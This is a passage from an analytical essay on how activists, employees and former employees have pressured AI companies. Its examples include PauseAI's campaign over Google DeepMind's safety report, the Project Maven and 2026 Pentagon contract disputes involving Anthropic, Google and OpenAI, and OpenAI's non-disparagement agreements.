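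This condition can produce complementarity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change would cost a company 12, negotiators can offer benefits worth 5, and a campaign threatens harm worth 9. Neither group would succeed alone, but together they reach 14 and the company agrees. In the test from the start, the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the highest possible value. If the benefits were worth 13 and the harm 14, either group would succeed alone, and the sum would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

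Both results depend on the demand being all or nothing. Baron and Diermeier also consider a case in which activists can ask for more or less, and each further improvement costs the company the same amount. In that case, rewards and threats together win exactly the sum of what each would win alone, so the two are not complements.

Competition between companies can restore the complementarity between cooperative and confrontational groups. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models two firms, a cooperative group that can work with only one of them, and a confrontational group that will attack the other. Partnership with the cooperative group brings a firm a reward and protects it from attack, so the firms bid for it by offering to improve their conduct. In the simplest version, with identical firms and no favouritism, each offers r + h, the reward plus the harm avoided.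 A stronger threat from the confrontational group therefore lets the cooperative group extract more.

In that version, the chosen firm concedes r + h and the other, under attack, concedes h, for a total of r + 2h. Alone, the cooperative group would get r, and the confrontational group would get h if it could run only one campaign. Having both groups therefore produces an extra h, because the same threat wins concessions from both firms. Complementarity in this model depends on campaigns being scarce. If the confrontational group could attack both firms at once, it would win 2h on its own and the extra gain would disappear.

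Baron and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which participants played the two activists and two invented internet advertising firms, one of which already had a basic privacy policy. Offers to the cooperative activist rose with the threatened harm. The firm with the existing policy offered less than its rival but was still more likely to win the partnership. The researchers designed the experiment to estimate how people behave in these roles, not to test the theory. Still, the payoffs drove the participants' choices, and their opinions of the other players made little difference.

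### Adding a race

The basic condition leaves out an important cost, which is the ground a company loses to rivals that do not follow. Let g be the value of that ground and f the chance that the rivals do follow. The company now concedes when

r + h ≥ c + (1 − f)g.

Suppose a campaign has a one-in-four chance of costing a company $80 million in lost business, so the expected harm is $20 million. The campaigners demand a three-month delay, which would directly cost the company $12 million, and they offer no reward. If rivals did not delay too, the company would also lose customers worth $30 million. These numbers are invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars.

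| | Rivals certain to follow | Rivals certain to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the campaign | 20 | 20 |
| Direct cost of conceding | 12 | 12 |
| Expected loss to rivals | 0 | 30 |
| Total cost of conceding | 12 | 42 |
| Decision | Concede | Refuse |

The pressure is the same in both columns. It succeeds only if the company thinks there is at least a 73% chance that its rivals will follow, or if the campaigners more than double the harm they threaten.

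Companies that buy eggs faced a race too. They told advocates that they feared losing ground to competitors, and the fear was reasonable. Cage-free eggs cost American shoppers 21 to 23 cents more per dozen, and in one study 55% of consumers would pay nothing extra for them. But eggs are only one of thousands of products a grocer sells, which limited the risk, and campaigners reduced it further by winning pledges from all 25 of the largest grocers, mostly with the same distant deadline. State laws bound some of the rivals that would not pledge. The race term also suggests why broken pledges might spread. A grocer that sees competitors missing their deadlines has less reason to expect them to follow its lead, so keeping its own promise looks more expensive.

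An AI company that delays a model has more to lose, because its customers can move to whichever company has the best model. A competitor's lead may also grow over time, since companies use their models to help build the next ones. A pause is therefore one of the hardest concessions to win by pressuring a single company.

Campaigners can ask for something that costs the company less. If publishing a safety report on time would cost a company $2 million and give its rivals an advantage worth $3 million, a threat to cost it $20 million is four times as large as campaigners need. They can also ask for a promise that takes effect only if the other companies make it too. That removes the expected loss to rivals, although the promise changes nothing until the others agree. Or they can seek a law that binds every company, but then the outcome depends mainly on a legislature.

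Rivalry between companies sometimes helps activists. Baron and Diermeier find that when several companies could be the next target, each has a reason to improve before a campaign begins, in the hope that the activists will choose another company. This can lead to a race to the top, but it requires activists who can do enough harm that companies want to avoid them, and who are willing to leave a company alone once it has improved.

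Such a commitment may be difficult for people who want to stop AI development. If a company expects activists to follow each concession with another demand, it has little reason to make the first one. The Humane League can promise a grocer some relief from campaigning over eggs, but a group that wants to halt frontier AI can offer a company little relief in return for a safety report.

The model also predicts that activists will pick companies that seem likely to respond, and will demand more of those that already behave better. AI campaigners have concentrated on companies that say they care about safety, as in the November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe. But in a race, if only the most responsive company gives way, it loses ground to competitors that care less about the danger.

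### Google DeepMind and the late report

PauseAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, asked for relatively little in its best-documented campaign against a company. In 2025 it accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking promises the company had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google had agreed to test its models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to be open about the process, including any part governments played in it.

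Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune on 9 April, drew attention to the omission. A week later Google published a model card, a short document describing the model and its tests. On 28 April Google added that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the source of these dates, PauseAI complains that later technical reports also did not name the testers or state whether any government had been involved.

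PauseAI then protested outside the company's London office at the end of June. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (PauseAI, 2025) calls it the group's biggest protest yet. A hundred people had registered on PauseAI's event page, and about 60 came. Google had already published and amended the model card by then, so the protest cannot have caused either step. The earlier press criticism might have, but Google published the card on the same day it moved the model from an experimental to a preview release, and could have planned to do so.

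The campaign continued in Parliament. PauseAI's British members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 parliamentarians from several parties. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. The letter called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (reproduced in PauseAI, 2025). Nolan (2025) reported the accusation in Fortune.

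Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. TIME reported that the institute had received the model only after its release. The campaign therefore helped reveal one fact that Google had left out of its own reports, but Google did not accept that it had broken a promise.

The letter gave PauseAI's complaint the backing of people with much better access to government than its members had. But the parliamentarians could not decide when Google released a model, and the letter did not threaten a particular law or penalty. DeepMind employees do not appear to have publicly cited the protest or the letter to argue for earlier reports. They may have done so privately. For example, a researcher who had been asking for more time to write the report could have pointed to the complaint from 60 politicians.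 That would be a plausible case of complementarity, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

### Hunger strikes and a threat

In September 2025, protesters began hunger strikes outside two AI companies. In San Francisco, Guido Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop building ever more powerful AI. In London, Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind. He asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too.

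Trazzi had found an earlier PauseAI protest too small and too brief. He told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, in an interview for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that people who want to pressure a company need to come every day and be "actually annoying". Transformer describes a handful of strikers across the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. The companies did not agree to their demands.

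Trazzi's demand largely avoided the race problem because it was conditional. DeepMind could have accepted it and would have had to stop only if its rivals did too. Its refusal suggests that the race was not the only obstacle, or that the strike put too little pressure on the company to win even this limited promise. The strikers attracted press attention but had no obvious way to reduce DeepMind's income. Reichstadter appealed to employees, whom AI companies need, and employees at several of these companies have petitioned against military contracts. However, there is little public sign that staff at Anthropic or DeepMind took up the strikers' demands.

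In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist had reportedly threatened it. According to Transformer, the activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes the development of superintelligent AI. The threat was not accompanied by a public demand or a crowd, and the company treated it as a matter for its security staff and the authorities. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI already barred its members from illegal activity, which makes it easier for officials and companies to distinguish it from more radical groups.

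Even so, an incident like this could make insiders' work harder. An employee who shares some of the protesters' concerns has more to explain to colleagues after a threat to the office, and the company has a legitimate reason to keep campaigners away from its staff.

### What radicals do for moderates

Experiments on the radical flank effect give some reason to think that disruptive tactics can help moderate groups, at least with the public. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group whose tactics and goals varied.

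Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical goals did not have this effect. When the tactics were radical, the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. But participants were reacting to short descriptions, and in a real campaign people also hear from opponents who want them to see the whole movement as one group.

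In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues examined a real campaign. They surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. The group wanted an end to new oil and gas projects. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

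An increase of 2.6 percentage points in a short time is substantial for an established organisation. But the study had no comparison group shielded from the protests, and a United Nations climate conference took place in Egypt at the same time. The result may also transfer poorly to AI. Friends of the Earth was a household name in Britain, whereas most people would struggle to name a moderate AI safety group that could benefit from the contrast.

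Neither study measured a company's behaviour. Surveys can show that people think better of a moderate group, but a company also needs to know whether those people will buy less from it, refuse to work for it or vote for a law that restricts it. Stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour, even for eggs. In one American survey, 46% of a grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise, but in another, 56% of egg consumers did not know whether their grocery stores had made one.

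The experiment by Baron and colleagues is closer to a company's decision because it measured offers instead of attitudes. It supports a radical flank effect based on harm, in which firms pay more for a partner that can protect them. It gives little support to the idea that they pay more because moderates seem nicer by comparison. If the same is true of AI companies, an unpopular protest might raise public support for moderate groups without changing the companies' decisions.

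### The dispute over a mass movement

Some AI safety advocates think a much larger movement is needed. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, argued in a 2025 report that most AI advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The group thinks social movements may be well suited to AI because the technology changes quickly and affects many parts of life. They could push companies and politicians towards the caution the public already wants. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

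The record of inside work supports this argument. Transformer credits insiders with a 2023 American executive order on AI, parts of the European Union's AI Act and the recruitment of leading researchers to the UK AI Security Institute. But President Trump rescinded the executive order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched a network of political fundraising committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour their agenda. Policies that depend on a few sympathetic officials may not survive such opposition without voters who care about them.

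Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that the climate movement gains from having groups with different tactics. Some try to change how the public thinks, while others lobby, buy shares to influence energy companies or support candidates. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in a campaign for home insulation. The public disliked the tactics, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with bringing attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Rogers and Social Change Lab also contributed to the Just Stop Oil study, so some of the best evidence for their argument comes from the people making it.

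Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks AI is badly suited to a broad coalition. Leicht expects simplistic messages to take over the movement, which would then "muddy the policy conversation" with misguided or unworkable proposals. A popular campaign would also link reasonable safety organisations with protesters whom officials see as cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, shares the first worry and points out that safety researchers and other critics of AI have trouble agreeing on the facts about data centres' water use.

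Rogers accepts that a movement can become polarised and that violence can discredit all of it, but thinks technical experts underestimate the public. PauseAI's American branch tries to limit polarisation by welcoming anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their worry about AI, and by appealing to both parties. Felix de Simone, its organising director, says climate change became partisan in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid the same result "at all costs".

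Much of the disagreement is about whether a large coalition can keep to a precise demand. Rogers says the climate movement had disagreements too, but its members shared the goal of limiting warming. Screenwriters who want protection from AI, residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who fear human extinction do not yet have such a shared goal. Rogers thinks they might find one if they met regularly. Without one, Leicht's objection would be especially serious for legislation, because an angry coalition with no agreed text leaves the drafting to others, including the companies.

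The cage-free campaigns do not clearly favour either side. They won their pledges with a simple demand, but without a mass movement. Four professional groups with a few million dollars could frighten grocers, who had brands to protect and competitors making the same promise. This suggests that campaigners who want modest concessions from AI companies, such as timely safety reports, could do more by finding something the companies fear losing than by recruiting more supporters.

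A large movement has a better chance of changing the law, and a law can end the race between the companies it covers, but passing one can take a long time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined pressure on lawmakers with popular support and persuaded the public quickly. Even so, Parliament did not ban the trade until 20 years after the main abolition committee was founded in 1787, and slavery in the British colonies took roughly another three decades to end.

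## Employees and military contracts at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The protesters outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 had little leverage over either company. Employees have more, because the companies depend on them to build their models. In 2018 thousands of Google employees opposed the company's work on a military programme called Project Maven. Google gave up the work and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, and a year later its employees failed to stop a much broader agreement with the Pentagon.

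### Project Maven

Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse video from surveillance drones. Google supplied software and engineering help to label objects in the footage for human analysts. Google called its work "non-offensive", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*, but better labelling could also help the military aim drone strikes.

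Google employees leaked information about the Maven contract to journalists, then signed a letter against it after the press reported the story, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The signatories wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". Their letter, reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), asked Google to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy against such work. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting. *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018) reported that by mid-May about 4,000 employees had signed and about a dozen were leaving in protest.

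Academics outside Google supported the employees. ICRAC, a network of scholars who oppose autonomous weapons, published an open letter titled *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. The signatories asked Google to end the Maven contract, stay out of military technology, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. By 25 June the letter had 1,179 signatures, including that of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

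Google let the contract expire. On 7 June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for use in weapons, or for surveillance that breached international norms. The academics had wanted more. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who had signed their letter, noted in *An open letter* (casilli.fr, 2018) that Google still intended to work with the military.

Maven is a good candidate for complementarity between insiders and outsiders. Outsiders could hardly have protested against a contract they did not know about, so without the leak they had almost no chance of success. Other employees learned about the contract from the press, and many signed the petition, which seems unlikely to have grown so large without that coverage. The academics' letter probably mattered less, since more than 3,100 employees had already signed by the time it appeared, and Google might have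 given way to its staff without it.

In February 2025, six years and eight months after making the pledge, Google revised its principles and removed the pledge from its public website. Google had written the principles itself, and the employees had won no contract or law that obliged the company to keep them.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation goes in a direction they dislike. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit takes away something the organisation needs, such as customers or skilled staff. Hirschman suggested that exit and voice are each often more powerful when the other is present, according to a summary in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026), a study of online communities.

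Google's employees used both exit and voice. A company as large as Google could easily lose a dozen people, but their departure made it more believable that some of the other signatories would follow. Managers could learn from the petition why people were leaving and what would make them stay. But exit can also weaken voice, because people who have left can no longer sign an internal petition or argue in a meeting.

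Employees' threats to quit are strongest when the company would struggle to replace them. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He attributed their successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power they had because AI talent was scarce and in high demand.

The harm that a company should expect from an employee revolt is roughly

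h = N × q × k,

where N is the number of employees who object, q is the chance that each will leave over the issue, and k is what it costs the company to lose one of them. Suppose that 4,000 employees object, one in 20 would leave, and each departure costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If 1,000 object, one in 50 would leave and each departure costs $500,000, it is only $10 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a petition with a quarter of the signatures can carry a twentieth of the threat.

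Each of the three factors may have fallen at Google since 2018. Some of the evidence comes from a Fortune article, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), which includes interviews with current and former staff. One of them, Laura Nolan (not the reporter), resigned from Google over Maven. She said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder to gather objectors. She also thought that layoffs had weakened employees, and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. A researcher at Google DeepMind agreed that automation had made a revolt like the one in 2018 harder.

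Both have a stake in the argument, and neither measured how much losing an employee now harms Google. AI may also have changed that harm more for some employees than for others. A company that needs fewer programmers might still badly need to keep the few people who know how to train its best model.

*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) gives a similar picture of the wider industry, based on interviews with 44 American tech workers who had helped organise their colleagues. It describes jobs becoming less secure and workers lacking ways to hold their employers to ethical standards. But the interviewees were already active, so the study cannot show how willing an ordinary employee would be to join them.

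Rival employers affect q in two ways. Competition for researchers makes it easier for them to leave, which makes their threat to quit more credible. But someone who leaves in protest over military terms needs an employer that has refused similar ones. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted military terms similar to Google's, and among the leading AI developers only Anthropic had refused.

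Shares in the company could also make employees either more or less willing to object or resign. Employees who would forfeit shares by resigning have a reason to stay, and those who expect a military contract to raise the share price have a reason not to object. But employees who have already made a fortune from their shares can afford to leave. It is uncertain how these effects balance, partly because few people have studied them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that research on collective action around algorithms has mostly covered users of online platforms and gig workers, and has paid little attention to AI workers inside companies and universities. Restrictions on what departing staff may say can further reduce the pressure that resignations put on a company, because they hide the reasons for leaving.

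### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 Anthropic, as a company, took the position that Google's employees had taken in 2018. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

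That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

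Pete Hegseth, the Trump administration's Secretary of War, ordered on 9 January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the limits.

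Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon completed the paperwork on 3 March.

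### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was holding out, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

Signatures on the open letter rose quickly. The Decoder counted 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand.

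The organisers did not work for either company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that each signatory was a current employee but let signatories withhold their names from the public. About half did, by Engadget's count. Anonymity probably encouraged people who feared for their jobs to sign. It also made the threat of resignations harder to judge, because managers could not tell whether the unnamed half included researchers who would be hard to replace.

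The letter addressed the problem of a race between companies. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the employees: "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The employees hoped that making their views known across both companies would make each management more confident that the other would hold out. But they could speak only for themselves, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

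More than 100 people who worked on AI at Google also wrote, more privately, to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported that workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies signed their own letters. In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote jointly again, this time to the US government about the pace of AI development.

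### The deals at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's limits, so employees objected and customers boycotted ChatGPT when the company accepted "all lawful use". Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, left over the dispute. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

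Google reached its agreement about two months later. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against it when news of the likely deal leaked, and the number of signatures later grew to about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent it. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
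| Permitted use | All lawful use | Any lawful purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | Apparently some contractual guarantee against certain kinds | Not "intended" for mass surveillance, but no enforceable limit |
| Safety filters | No published duty to remove them | Must adjust them at the government's request |
| Pressure from employees | Open dissent and at least one senior resignation | About a thousand signatures |
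| Pressure from customers | Boycotts of ChatGPT | Much less public attention |
| Company's response | Apology and promise to renegotiate | Defence of the deal |

The contract terms in the table come from legal experts whom Beatrice Nolan interviewed. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, warned that OpenAI had published less of its contract than Google had, so other clauses might undermine OpenAI's assurances. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's place.

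This is one of the few comparisons in AI that resemble the test for complementarity. Employees objected at both companies, but only OpenAI also faced a well-publicised boycott, and only OpenAI promised to change its terms, as one would expect if pressure from customers made employees' objections more effective.

There are other explanations. OpenAI had contradicted its own public statement, which gave it more to apologise for, and it depends on ChatGPT far more than Google depends on Gemini. By the time Google signed, the other companies had made such deals look normal. It is also unclear how many customers OpenAI lost. The boycott alone might have produced the apology, and these cases can't rule that out because no company faced angry customers without angry employees.

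### The government's case and the courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Its opponents had a serious argument that an elected government decides how to fight wars, and that a general planning an operation needs to know the equipment will work. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier could have a veto over the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of vital AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

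The Pentagon also had a practical worry, that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that an Anthropic executive had raised this doubt by asking a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic attributed the incident to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

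Judge Rita Lin of the California court first blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company had no way to reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that its two limits existed only in the contract. The government's behaviour also seemed inconsistent to her. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here".

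The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, and on 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | A 2018 supply-chain security law |
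| Relevant risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product, even with good intentions |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is installed, but the majority gave this little weight because the company trains each new version and the Pentagon will need new versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the military cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from carrying out some government requests. In the best-documented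 example, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress had not meant it to punish a contractor for openly enforcing limits the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

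On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

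### A company on the outside

In the Maven dispute, Google's management made the decision and the company's employees were the insiders. In 2026, Hegseth and the president made the decision. Anthropic began as an insider, with a security clearance, a contract and three months of direct correspondence with a senior official. By March it had lost most of that access at the Pentagon and was relying on lawsuits and publicity, the usual tools of outsiders.

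Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. They were insiders at their own companies but outsiders to the Pentagon, which did not directly need their labour and could not lose them by refusing their demands. Fifteen groups, including former military leaders and civil liberties organisations, filed briefs for Anthropic in that court. The government won with only one such brief on its side, filed by Thayer.

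Anthropic itself also combined inside and outside work, and this may have hurt it. While exchanging drafts with Michael, Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons and discussed those dangers in an interview with The New York Times. In his memo recommending the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press" during private negotiations.

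The two courts' findings imply different answers to whether publicity hurt Anthropic. If Lin is right that the government was retaliating against criticism, speaking out made the punishment worse. But if the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal alone explains the exclusion, Anthropic would have been excluded even if Amodei had stayed silent. Publicity did not help Anthropic keep both its limits and its contract on either account. Quiet negotiation might also have failed, because the Pentagon had fixed its demand in January, before most of the public argument.

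The designation also weakened employees at other companies. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When Google's employees asked for similar limits in April, their managers could cite that example to argue that refusing the Pentagon's terms carried serious legal and commercial risks. In 2018, by contrast, Google could give its employees what they wanted by letting one contract expire.

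## Former OpenAI employees, 2024 to 2025

Former employees can no longer threaten to quit, and their knowledge of the company slowly goes out of date. But they no longer need its approval, so they may be more independent than current employees. In 2024 and 2025, former OpenAI employees exposed contracts that had kept them quiet, asked for protection for people who warn about AI, and opposed the company's plan to free itself from the nonprofit that controlled it.

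### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

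In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI allowed people to exit on condition that they gave up their voice. The threat to their equity could deter criticism even if the company never carried it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a former employee has $2 million in equity and sees a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it for criticizing the company. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $200,000. The secrecy also kept new recruits from learning what they would face when they left.

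At least one person, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and left. He had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. After Piper's article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he called himself "genuinely embarrassed". Piper then published documents signed by Altman that gave the company broad power over employees' equity.

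Meanwhile, current employees were raising concerns inside the company. On 23 May, about a week after the first article, OpenAI released most former staff from the ban on criticism. The company told them it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

This reversal is good evidence that insiders and outsiders complement each other. As in the Maven dispute, outsiders could not object until the contract became public, and former employees had each faced the company alone. Publication also let current staff complain openly. But the concession was easy to make, because it cost OpenAI little money and gave no ground to competitors, and the terms had probably become an obstacle to hiring.

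### A right to warn

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

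The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about their systems' dangers and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise these companies effectively, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevent staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be ignoring those concerns.

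Whistleblower laws did not solve this problem, because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. An engineer who reports that the company has cut the testing of a dangerous model from two months to a week, for example, may be describing something legal. California has since given some AI employees protection for warnings about severe risks.

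The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity.
- They would create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff raise concerns publicly, provided trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

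The signatories limited the fourth principle, which is the most demanding for a company, by accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and should try the anonymous channel first once an adequate one exists.

All four principles still depended on the companies' consent. William Saunders, one of the signatories, took the argument to lawmakers. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee in September that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions on their own. He asked for mandatory transparency and an independent oversight body, and attached the letter to his testimony. Others have since left the industry and spoken out, including Jacob Coxon, who issued a public warning when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

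### The charity in control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise more money than donors would give. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Any returns above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

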